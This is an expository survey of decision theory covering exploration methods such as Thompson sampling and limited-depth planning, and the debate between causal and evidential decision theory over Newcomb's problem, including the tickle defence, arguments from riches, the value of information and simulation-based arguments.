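But Thompson sampling is meant to help an agent learn over repeated choices. In this example, either A or B shows whether Model 1 is true, so from the second round on the agent gets 8.8 on average. It expects a total of 13.28 over two rounds, compared with 12 for choosing C twice, and 83.68 over ten rounds, compared with 60. Starting with B would be slightly better, with 13.6 over two rounds, but the agent would have to plan ahead to discover that. Thompson sampling explores without planning. It chooses each act with about the probability that the agent assigns to that act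 being best, so it explores less as the agent becomes more certain.

Thompson sampling can even find the truth where exact maximization would not. A tribe with a credence of 5% that the sun will rise without its ritual, and a discount factor of 0.99, would never skip the ritual if it maximized exactly. If it used Thompson sampling, it would skip the ritual with a probability of about 5% each morning, and the first skip would show whether the sun rises without it. By the tribe's own credences, though, that skip had a 95% chance of bringing a day without sun.

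Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that an agent of this kind comes to act as it would if it knew the true model, if two conditions hold. The first, a technical condition related to ergodicity, is roughly that an early mistake must not permanently change what the agent can learn later. The second is that indistinguishable models must recommend the same policy. Models 2 and 3 satisfy this because both recommend B. Ortega and Braun accept that their rule can be seen as a heuristic approximation to exact Bayesian planning.

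Other results bound an agent's regret, which is how much it loses while it learns. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) notes that with $K$ acts and $T$ rounds, worst-case regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$, whatever method the agent uses. Causal knowledge can improve on this in more favourable cases. If the outcome has $n$ direct causes with $k$ possible values each, and the agent already knows how its acts affect those causes, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k^n T}$. For example, an agent that can set each of ten two-valued variables to either value or leave it alone has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ acts, but if only two of these variables directly cause the outcome, $k^n$ is 4.

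Optimism is another way to make an agent explore. *Graph-Agnostic Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) describes an agent that keeps every model that is still plausible and chooses the intervention with the highest predicted payoff in any of them. In the three-model example, it would try A first because A might yield 10, and it would move to B if A yielded nothing. While many models remain plausible, the agent may waste trials on interventions that look good only in false ones.

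### Searching to a limited depth

The methods above reduce the number of models. An agent can also reduce the number of futures by planning only a few rounds ahead and ignoring everything after that.

An agent that considers only the current round chooses C in the three-model example. Because it learns nothing from C, it chooses C in every later round too and gets 6 each time, when it could have averaged 8.8. Planning over two rounds is enough to correct this, because starting with B is then worth 4.8 + 8.8 = 13.6, compared with 12 for starting with C.

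Often the agent would have to look much further ahead. Suppose the tribe has 5% credence that the ritual is unnecessary and does not discount the future. Over $n$ days, skipping the ritual only on the first day has an expected value of $0.05 \times 10n + 0.95 \times 9(n - 1)$, while always performing it has a value of $9n$. Skipping is better only if $n$ is above 171. A tribe that plans a month ahead would find no reason to experiment, however long it expects to survive.

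A limited search can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent plans inconsistently over time if it always looks the same number of rounds ahead, because its horizon moves forward each round. Suppose a prize grows by 1 every day until the agent takes it. If the agent considers only today and tomorrow, it plans to take the prize tomorrow. The next day it makes the same plan, so it never takes the prize. An agent that plans for a fixed lifetime avoids this problem and takes the prize on the last day. But it has to search all the way to the end of that lifetime, which the limited search was meant to avoid.

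### How well agents do without knowing the graph

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods of causal Bayesian optimization with ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses no causal graph. They used eight simulated problems and ran each method 20 times. No method was best on every problem, and ordinary Bayesian optimization was among the strongest on several.

Six of the causal methods received the true graph. The seventh, Causal Entropy Optimization, had to learn it, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary method, which also lacked the graph. After 100 trials on a small artificial problem, Causal Entropy Optimization scored 0.65 and the ordinary method scored 0.35. On a problem based on ecological data, Causal Entropy Optimization scored 0.34 and the ordinary method scored 0.80. Learning about causes can therefore use up trials that an agent could have spent looking directly for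 a good intervention. Huang and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge helps most when it rules out many useless interventions, or when existing data already give good estimates of what interventions would do.

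## The case for and against two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

An agent facing Newcomb's problem needs only two world models, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. If $q$ is the agent's credence that the box is full, and utility is proportional to money, Lewis's averaging rule gives

$$EU(\text{one-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$EU(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1 - q) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$$

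Two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever $q$ is, so the agent can follow CDT without any view about what is in the box or how accurate the predictor is.

EDT does need the predictor's accuracy. At 99%, its values are

$$V(\text{one-box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{two-box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

EDT would recommend one-boxing even with a very poor predictor, since any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

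### The dominance argument

Two-boxers can reach their conclusion without any averaging. Their argument has three premises:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.
2. The agent's choice has no effect on what is in it.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both.

The conclusion also depends on a dominance principle, under which an agent should choose an act that is better in every state if the states are independent of the acts.

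The first premise is hard to deny without changing the story, for example by supposing that money can get into the box after the choice. One-boxers usually accept the premise but deny that it matters. They argue that the agent doesn't know what is in the box and has to act on its evidence, which includes its own choice.

The second premise is false if we read "if the agent took one box" as a backtracking conditional. Lewis sets such conditionals aside in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He thinks one-boxers are moved instead by conditionals like "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are moved by ones like "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Someone who has decided to take both boxes can accept both sentences, so the dispute is about which kind of conditional should guide a choice.

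The usual objection to the third premise assumes that the predictor cannot be wrong. Nobody then leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Jordan Howard Sobel's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, is that someone who one-boxes and gets the million would still have done better by taking both. This will not persuade a one-boxer who thinks that only outcomes the agent might get are relevant. But the objection does not apply if the predictor is right 99% of the time, because all four outcomes are then possible.

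The two theories disagree over the remaining principle, dominance. It applies only when the states are independent of the acts, as the student's exam showed. "Full" and "empty" are causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice. According to Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each side therefore accuses the other of making the student's mistake. We can't tell from the student's case who is right, because "will pass" is neither causally nor probabilistically independent of the student's choice.

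The textbook also gives an argument for two-boxing that doesn't use the principle. Suppose a friend of the agent helped to prepare the boxes and has promised to signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without seeing the signal, and even if there is no such friend. Agents normally have to weigh probabilities because they don't know what a fully informed adviser would tell them to do, but in this case the agent does know.

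An evidentialist can answer that people who ignore the friend's advice to take both boxes usually leave with a million dollars. That is true, but the agent must then reject advice from someone who shares its goals and knows what is in the boxes. The evidentialist also has to accept that the agent would take both boxes if it learned what was in them, whatever the contents.

### The tickle defence

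Some evidentialists have tried to avoid the conflict by arguing that EDT recommends two-boxing as well. Ellery Eells developed this tickle defence in the early 1980s. He assumed that a rational agent's choice results from its beliefs and desires, and that the predictor's forecast depends on them too. If the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its choice tells it nothing further about the forecast. In symbols, if $C$ is the common cause, $S$ a sign of it and $E$ another of its effects, then

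$$P(E \mid C \wedge S) = P(E \mid C)$$

and philosophers say that $C$ *screens off* $S$ from $E$.

Suppose an agent examines its motives and concludes that the opaque box has a 10% chance of being full. If its motives screen off its choice from the box's contents, the chance is 10% whether it takes one box or two. One-boxing then has an evidential value of 100,000 and two-boxing has 101,000, so two-boxing is the better choice under EDT as well as CDT.

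The defence works only if the agent knows a lot about itself. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise these agents too. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows its motives may not know how they produce its choice. If it is unsure whether it maximizes expected utility, its choice is still informative.

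*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes artificial agents designed so that the tickle defence fails. One module holds the agent's model of the world, and another uses the utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first module has no access to the utility function or to the second module's calculations, so the agent has no tickle to observe.

Eells replied to Horwich's objection with a version in which the agent keeps updating on its own deliberation. Simon Huttegger developed this approach for Newcomb's problem in 2023, but noted that EDT and CDT can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. This exception is serious because a predictor who is right 99% of the time about undecided people plausibly knows more than they do. In Neal's version of the problem, as we saw, nothing the agent notices in itself changes its credence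 that the prediction matches its choice.

The exception may be welcome to evidentialists who want to smoke in the gene case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. They can say that the smoker notices a craving, while Newcomb's agent notices nothing comparable. The tickle defence is less useful to evidentialists who want to agree with CDT in every problem. Sobel argued that Eells's later version does not secure such agreement, and that where EDT does get the right answer, it does so for the wrong reasons. Vassend (2022) makes a related point in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. From a causal theorist's perspective, the tickle defence amounts to holding fixed a variable on the path from the common cause to the act, so EDT implicitly imitates causal reasoning.

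### Do one-boxers get rich by choosing well?

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Lewis phrases it as a taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The two sides agree on all the facts. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, a one-boxer, accepts that she would have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes, whatever the prediction was. She still thinks she chose correctly, and asks Chloe, a two-boxer, why she isn't rich if she's so smart.

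Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already given this reply, and James Joyce later endorsed it. The textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich by buying their tickets. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000.

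Although Lewis accepted this reply, he did not think it should persuade a one-boxer. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and openly promises to leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally *by EDT's standard*. There are three possibilities:

- If one-boxing is the irrational act, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. One-boxing is then excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
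- If two-boxing is the irrational act, the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT ranks the acts equally, the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT does not rank them equally.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no predictor could keep this promise to agents who believed it. An agent who follows EDT can never expect, when it chooses, that the irrational act will pay more. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality in a way the agent foresees, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise concludes that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

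Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, is not satisfied with the two-boxers' reply. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about the problem, quotes his claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends the reply and tries to identify where the argument from riches goes wrong. One version of the argument assumes that a rational choice maximizes the expected return. If "expected return" means the average return of people who make the choice, it is what EDT calculates, so the assumption begs the question. Wells thinks a better version infers that one-boxing is rational because its rationality best explains why one-boxers do better.

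Against this, Wells describes a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player seemed to have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be much richer because of their eye colour, although they leave $1,000 behind every time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise rich because they tend to have the kind of brain that the predictor rewards.

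Bluecomb shows that some players can end up richer than others without being more rational. But the analogy with Newcomb's problem is weaker than it looks. As Wells notes, EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because players know the colour of their own eyes and learn nothing about it from their choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know the result of the scan, and its choice is evidence about it. An evidentialist can say that this difference makes one-boxing rational. To rule that out, a two-boxer must assume that only an act's influence matters, which is the point in dispute.

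### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if evidence costs next to nothing, it is always rational to look at it before deciding. EDT violates this principle. An evidential agent would rather not look into the opaque box before choosing, because after looking it would take both boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, its expected payoff is $101,000 if it looks and $900,000, before any fee, if it does not. Wells points out that it would therefore pay up to $799,000 to choose without looking.

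A causal agent looks, since looking is free and cannot change the contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. This is a reason to prefer CDT that doesn't depend on intuitions about one-boxing. It would be a stronger reason if avoiding information made evidential agents worse off, but in this example they are still richer on average than causal agents after paying a fee below $799,000 to avoid it.

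Wells therefore constructed a case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which they end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and its contents are the same either way. After the toss, a predictor forecasts which the agent will do and sets a light:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
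|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Bill | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it. If the agent is sure that the predictor is right, EDT gives these values once it has looked:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

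If the light is on and the predictor forecast that the agent would pay, the box must contain the cheque, so paying is worth $6,000 − $3,000. If the light is on and the predictor forecast that the agent would take the box for free, the probability of a cheque is only 2/3. An evidential agent who looks will therefore pay for the box whether the light is on or off, although paying does not affect the contents. The agent can foresee this, and because the box is worth $1,000 on average, it expects to lose $2,000 if it looks. If it pays the fee and then takes the box for free, it loses only $1,000 on average, so it pays the fee.

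A causal agent looks at the light but ignores it and takes the box for free, gaining $1,000 on average. The causal agent had no better opportunities than the evidential agent, because a fair coin determined the box's contents for both. Wells concludes that this argument from riches is sound and counts against EDT.

An evidentialist could reply that the loss comes from a sequence of two choices, each the best available when the agent made it. If the agent could commit itself to taking the box for free, it would look at the light and do as well as the causal agent. Causal theorists have used a similar reply to defend CDT. The encyclopedia answers some of Ahmed's objections by saying that we should evaluate each choice in a sequence separately. Someone who accepts that defence cannot simply cite the total loss in Wells's example against the evidentialist. Wells can still ask why an agent with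 the same opportunities as everyone else should reliably do worse if every choice it makes is rational.

### Measuring a theory by imposing it

Sjölander complains that decision theorists say one theory does better than another without defining what doing better means. He proposes adding two variables to structural equations. $D$ is the decision theory an agent follows, and $M$ is the agent's model of the world, which may differ from the true equations. EDT and CDT are then rules for choosing an act based on $M$, while the true equations determine how well the agent does.

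To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow the same one, perhaps through education. A theory's performance is the average utility that would result:

$$\text{performance of } d = E(U(d))$$

where $U(d)$ is the utility an agent would get if an intervention set its decision theory to $d$. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on two conditions. Agents must have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to consider, and the theory must affect their utility only through the acts it recommends. With correct models of the same population, everyone who follows CDT chooses the same act, and so does everyone who follows EDT. CDT picks the act with the best average effect, so EDT cannot improve on it.

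Under the same conditions, a third theory, which Sjölander calls *personal decision theory*, does at least as well as any other. On this theory, each agent should choose what would be best for that agent, not what would be best on average. Suppose smoking gives 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while abstaining does the reverse. If everyone follows Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas it would be 1 if everyone followed personal decision theory. The comparison is generous to personal decision theory, because a correct model for it has to specify exactly what would happen to each agent. Real agents don't know this about themselves, which is why they need expected utilities.

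Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. Imposing a theory then changes the forecast as well as the act. Let $A_d$ and $Y_d$ be the act and the forecast that would result from imposing theory $d$. Its performance is

$$1{,}000\,P(A_d = \text{two-box}) + 1{,}000{,}000\,\big(1 - P(Y_d = \text{two-box})\big)$$

CDT and personal decision theory lead to two-boxing. EDT leads to one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let $\Delta$ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT performs better exactly when

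$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

If the predictor looks only at a person's age, sex and education, changing how people make decisions doesn't change its forecasts, so $\Delta$ is 0, and imposing EDT instead of CDT costs each person $1,000. Suppose instead that it scans people's brains, and would forecast two-boxing for 99% of people if everyone followed CDT but for only 1% if everyone followed EDT. Then $\Delta$ is 0.98, and the average payoff is $11,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

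These are the same values EDT gave at 99% accuracy, but they now describe the *effects* of imposing a theory. A two-boxer can therefore accept Sjölander's result. The policy-maker acts before the prediction and influences it, so even under CDT, the policy-maker should impose EDT when $\Delta$ is large. The agent chooses after the prediction and influences only whether it gets the extra $1,000. Sjölander's measure clearly shows which theory people should learn, but it doesn't settle what an agent already facing the boxes should choose.

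The measure also applies to rules that leave the choice partly to chance. Suppose a rule makes people two-box with probability $p$, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability $p^2$. Average winnings are highest at $p = 0.0005$, where they are 25 cents more than from always one-boxing.

### Reasons that do not start from the boxes

Arguments about Newcomb's problem tend to end in a standoff, so some philosophers look for support elsewhere. Bacon argued in 2022 that an agent should maximize its expectation of an act's *actual value*, and showed that only CDT does this. In Newcomb's problem, we can think of an act's actual value as what it would yield given what is actually in the box. The agent doesn't know the actual value of either act, but it knows that two-boxing's is $1,000 higher, so its best estimate of the difference is also $1,000. The argument connects CDT with the natural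 thought that an agent is trying to estimate how good its options really are. An evidentialist will accept the proof but deny that the expectation of actual value should guide choice.

Vassend argues for CDT from ordinary situations in which nobody predicts anything and no hidden cause links the act to the outcome. Sometimes the best act is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. According to Vassend, EDT cannot represent the reasoning behind this conclusion, even if it holds common causes fixed, as the tickle defence does. An evidentialist might reply that EDT only specifies how agents should use their probabilities and leaves open how they arrive at them. Vassend answers that there would be no difference between the two theories if both allowed probabilities to be justified in any way.

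### What philosophers think

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, last surveyed philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 people who answered accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and most of the rest gave some other answer. Another 714, or 40% of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough.

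Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a separate analysis of the data, reports that 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Only 48 decision theorists answered, about 35 for two boxes and 10 for one, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The arguments for two-boxing may look better the more closely people study them, or people who already find causal reasoning convincing may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

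## Newcomb's problem when the agent is unsure how the prediction was made

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty, provided the choice comes too late to affect the contents. Someone facing the boxes might not be certain of that. The predictor might be a conjuror who moves the money after seeing the choice, or the choice might affect an earlier event. Under CDT, the agent includes these possibilities when calculating expected utility, and even a very small credence in them can make the calculation favor one-boxing.

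### How much credence is enough

Let $q$ now be the agent's credence that its choice affects the box, and let $r$ be the reliability of that link. If the link exists, one-boxing makes the box full with probability $r$, and two-boxing makes it empty with probability $r$. If there is no link, the box is full with a fixed probability $f$.

| | The choice affects the box | The choice does not affect the box |
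|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1{,}000{,}000\,r$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,f$ |
| Take both boxes | $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,f + 1{,}000$ |

One-boxing is better by $1{,}000{,}000\,(2r-1) - 1{,}000$ in the first column and worse by 1,000 in the second. Weighting the columns by $q$ and $1-q$ gives

$$EU(\text{one-box}) - EU(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q(2r-1) - 1{,}000$$

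so the agent should take one box if $q(2r-1)$ is above 0.001. With a perfect link, a credence of just over 0.1% is enough. The threshold is 0.125% if the link works 90% of the time and 0.5% if it works 60% of the time. For an agent who is certain of the link, the condition becomes $r > 0.5005$, the same as EDT's.

The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $100,000, the agent would need a credence of 10%.

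In Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem (2001), the agent doesn't know whether the predictor has already made its move or has yet to make it. An agent that gave each possibility a credence of 1/2, and expected a predictor that had yet to move simply to reward one-boxing, would find one-boxing better by $499,000.

Some suspicions of trickery favour two-boxing. If a swindler always leaves the opaque box empty, two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000. A commenter on the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* would take both boxes for a similar reason, seeing no point in risking a loss on something that looks like a trick. A spiteful conjuror who removed the money from one-boxers would be a link with $r = 0$, and credence in such a conjuror would cancel an equal credence in a helpful one. But the predictor's record is evidence against the spiteful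 conjuror, who would have made the forecasts come out wrong.

### Can the story rule out such doubts?

Nozick's original paper set aside influence backwards in time. Neal goes further and requires participants to have such good evidence about the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. This makes $q$ zero, and CDT then recommends two-boxing.

A philosopher can stipulate that the choice cannot affect the box, but it is harder for readers to accept this intuitively. Even a reader who is 99.8% sure of it should take one box by CDT's own standard. So the feeling that one-boxing is sensible is weaker evidence against CDT than it looks, since it may come from a doubt the stipulation was supposed to exclude.

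Nozick also thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and that everyone would take both boxes if it was right 60% of the time. Neither theory predicts this pattern if $q$ is zero, since EDT already recommends one-boxing at 60% and CDT never does. CDT could explain it if a near-perfect record made people suspect a causal link. Neal, however, thinks many people would take only one box at 60%.

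Should a long record make the agent suspect a link? Suppose its initial credences are

- 99% that the predictor has no link to the choice and is right 90% of the time,
- 0.99% that the predictor has no link to the choice and is always right, and
- 0.01% that the choice affects the box, so that the forecast always turns out right.

At this point the agent should two-box. If it then learns that the predictor was right about each of the last 23 people, its credence in the link rises to just over 0.1%, and the agent should switch to one-boxing. After 100 correct forecasts, its credence in the link is about 1% and will not rise much further however long the record becomes, because a perfect predictor with no link would explain the record equally well. The agent needs another kind of evidence to separate those two hypotheses. For example, if observers behind the opaque box had watched its contents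 in earlier rounds and never seen them change, the agent could largely rule out cheating.

That evidence would not rule out backward causation, because the contents would already be in place when the observers looked. In 1954, the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a man who finds over several months that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and who can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought the man would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu's *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018) turns this into a Newcomb problem by supposing that saying the word costs twopence. The man is then twopence better off not saying it, whether or not the envelope contains a bill.

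Dummett at first described the link as "quasi-causal", but by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. If it is causation, CDT recommends paying. Price and Liu argue that this leaves causal theorists with a dilemma. If they define causation independently of rational choice, for example by requiring causes not to come after their effects, they have to explain why a rational agent should always respect that definition, even in the "Click!" case. If they instead define causation as whatever makes it rational to do one thing in order to get another, they have to know what it is rational to do before they can apply CDT.

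This is a serious challenge to CDT as a general theory, but it gives an agent in Newcomb's problem less reason to raise $q$. Dummett's argument assumes that no ordinary causal explanation is available, but Newcomb's problem has one. The predictor examined the agent beforehand, and whatever it found may also have influenced the choice.

### When approximation hides the decisive model

An agent with a small credence in a link also has to worry about how it computes the average. Suppose $q$ is 0.002 and the link is perfect. One-boxing is then better by 2,000 − 1,000 = $1,000. If the agent instead averages over a random sample of 100 models, the chance that none of them contains the link is

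$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$$

In that case, every sampled model favours two-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes about 82% of the time, although its own credences favour one-boxing. With 10,000 draws, it would make this mistake only about 1% of the time.

An agent that acts on its most probable model does worse, because it two-boxes whenever $q$ is below 1/2, even at $q = 0.4$, where one-boxing is better by $399,000. Evaluating the improbable model and giving the result a weight of 0.002 would be safer, but the agent can do this only if it has thought of the model.

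### Predictors that could exist

Knowing how the predictor works would remove many of these doubts. Neal describes a predictor that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into categories by facts such as height, birthplace, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then predicts each person's choice from how often people in the same category take one box.

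Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates at 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one.

The predictor cannot find out how often people take one box just by asking them, because people often act differently when real money is at stake. Neal's predictor instead runs fake trials, perhaps bribing witnesses to vouch for its accuracy. If people's behaviour in the trials shows that it could not achieve the accuracy it advertised, it tries again with a lower figure, until it can tell new participants the truth. A participant who knew about this might wonder whether the fake trials were over, but that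 is no reason to take one box, since the choice does not affect the contents in either a fake trial or a real one.

A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives some idea of how predictable people are. After 40 people had answered a series of Prisoner's Dilemma questions, Shafir and Tversky told them that a computer program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. About 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

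### What participants should believe

EDT and CDT can agree even when the predictor is accurate. If participants know their category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for that category, their choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

If participants don't know their category, perhaps because it depends on a gene, they should expect the predictor to be right about them as often as about anyone else. Neal also considers people who know their category but not how its members tend to choose. In one example, the predictor is right 70% of the time and uses two categories, which contain 80% and 20% of the population. After choosing, participants in the larger category should be about 72% confident that the prediction was right, and those in the smaller category about 63%, whichever option they chose.

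Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor does not. In another of Neal's examples, one person in five has a trait that the predictor cannot detect. Those who know they have it should be only 56% confident that the forecast was right. That is still well above the 50.05% threshold, so EDT recommends one box, while CDT recommends two. Neal concedes that real people know far more about themselves than his models can include, and that it is an empirical question whether anyone could build a fully valid version, but his argument requires only that we can easily imagine one.

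### The impersonal version and the case for two boxes

Neal also proposes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty otherwise. Suppose participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, consider these equally likely, and regard themselves as typical. For someone who takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

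$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

One-boxing therefore has an evidential value of 800,000, and two-boxing has one of 201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers cannot use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against them.

Neal uses this to connect the smoking case to the standard problem. He begins with a version of the smoking case in which everybody wants to smoke, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people more likely to reason in a way that leads them to smoke. There is no special craving to notice, so the tickle defence does not help. Neal thinks that people should still smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. He thinks the same reasoning supports taking both boxes in the impersonal problem, and in the standard problem when the forecast comes from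 categories.

The common causes in these cases are harder to picture than a lesion. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. Any of these differences might influence how people choose, and the predictor might use library records or bowling scores to make its forecasts. Neal argues that participants who knew all the causal connections would see that taking both boxes was best. Since this is true whatever the connections are, participants who don't know them should also take both boxes. He suspects that the complexity misleads one-boxers.

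Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, rejects this kind of inference in reply to a similar argument by John Pollock. People's choice is evidence about what is in the box only until they learn the common cause, so Ahmed thinks the right choice can differ before and after they learn it. Neal's inference relies on the dominance reasoning that evidentialists already reject. The impersonal problem is harder for them, because it separates the evidential case for one-boxing from the fact that one-boxers usually end up richer. An evidentialist could still compare whole populations, since everyone gets the million in a population where most people take one box, but no participant can choose which population to belong to.

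### When the agent may be the prediction

Neal doubts that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time by sorting people into categories. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks, so the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues similarly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). People could base their choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person.

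The copy would think it was a real participant facing two boxes. So anyone who faces the boxes may be the copy, and the copy's choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box. Let $s$ be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose it wants the real participant to have as much money as possible. Taking one box instead of two gains the real participant $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real:

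$$EU(\text{one-box}) - EU(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,s - 1{,}000\,(1 - s)$$

This is positive if $s$ is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Neal sets $s$ at 1/2, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing without backward causation. Many theorists want a theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without advising against harmless acts in medical cases. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether CDT can do this if agents take seriously the possibility that they are simulated.

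The argument assumes that the copy would be conscious. Neal accepts *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If the copy had no experiences, an agent with experiences would know it was not the copy, and Neal agrees that it should then two-box. But an agent doesn't need to be confident in functionalism to one-box. With a credence of 1% in functionalism, and an even chance of being the copy if functionalism is true, $s$ is 0.5%, five times the threshold.

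Detailed simulation may also be physically impossible. Quantum mechanics does not allow a perfect copy of a person's physical state, so simulation could work only if thought depends on coarser features of the brain, and nobody knows whether it does. A predictor could exactly copy an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, but Neal treats that as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one.

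The value of $s$ depends on the agent's *self-locating beliefs*, its beliefs about who or where it is in the world. Neal's even split is natural if the agent knows that there is exactly one copy and has no evidence about whether it is the copy or the original. An announcement from the predictor that "you are the real participant" would not help, because an accurate simulation would have to include it too.

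The answer is less clear if the agent only suspects that the predictor uses a simulation, a case Neal sets aside. Let $t$ be the agent's credence that the predictor uses one. If $s$ is $t/2$, the agent should take one box when $t$ is above about 0.2%. But some philosophers think that a hypothesis becomes more probable if it implies that more observers are in the agent's situation. On that view, $s$ is $t/(1+t)$ and the threshold for $t$ is 0.1%. Either way, a participant who is told that the predictor uses categories has to be very sure of it for CDT to recommend taking two boxes.

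The most doubtful assumption is that the copy cares about the real participant. The predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so the copy will never spend the money. If the copy cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. The agent should then decide as if it were real, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here, but suggests that someone designing an agent would want its copies to care about the original.

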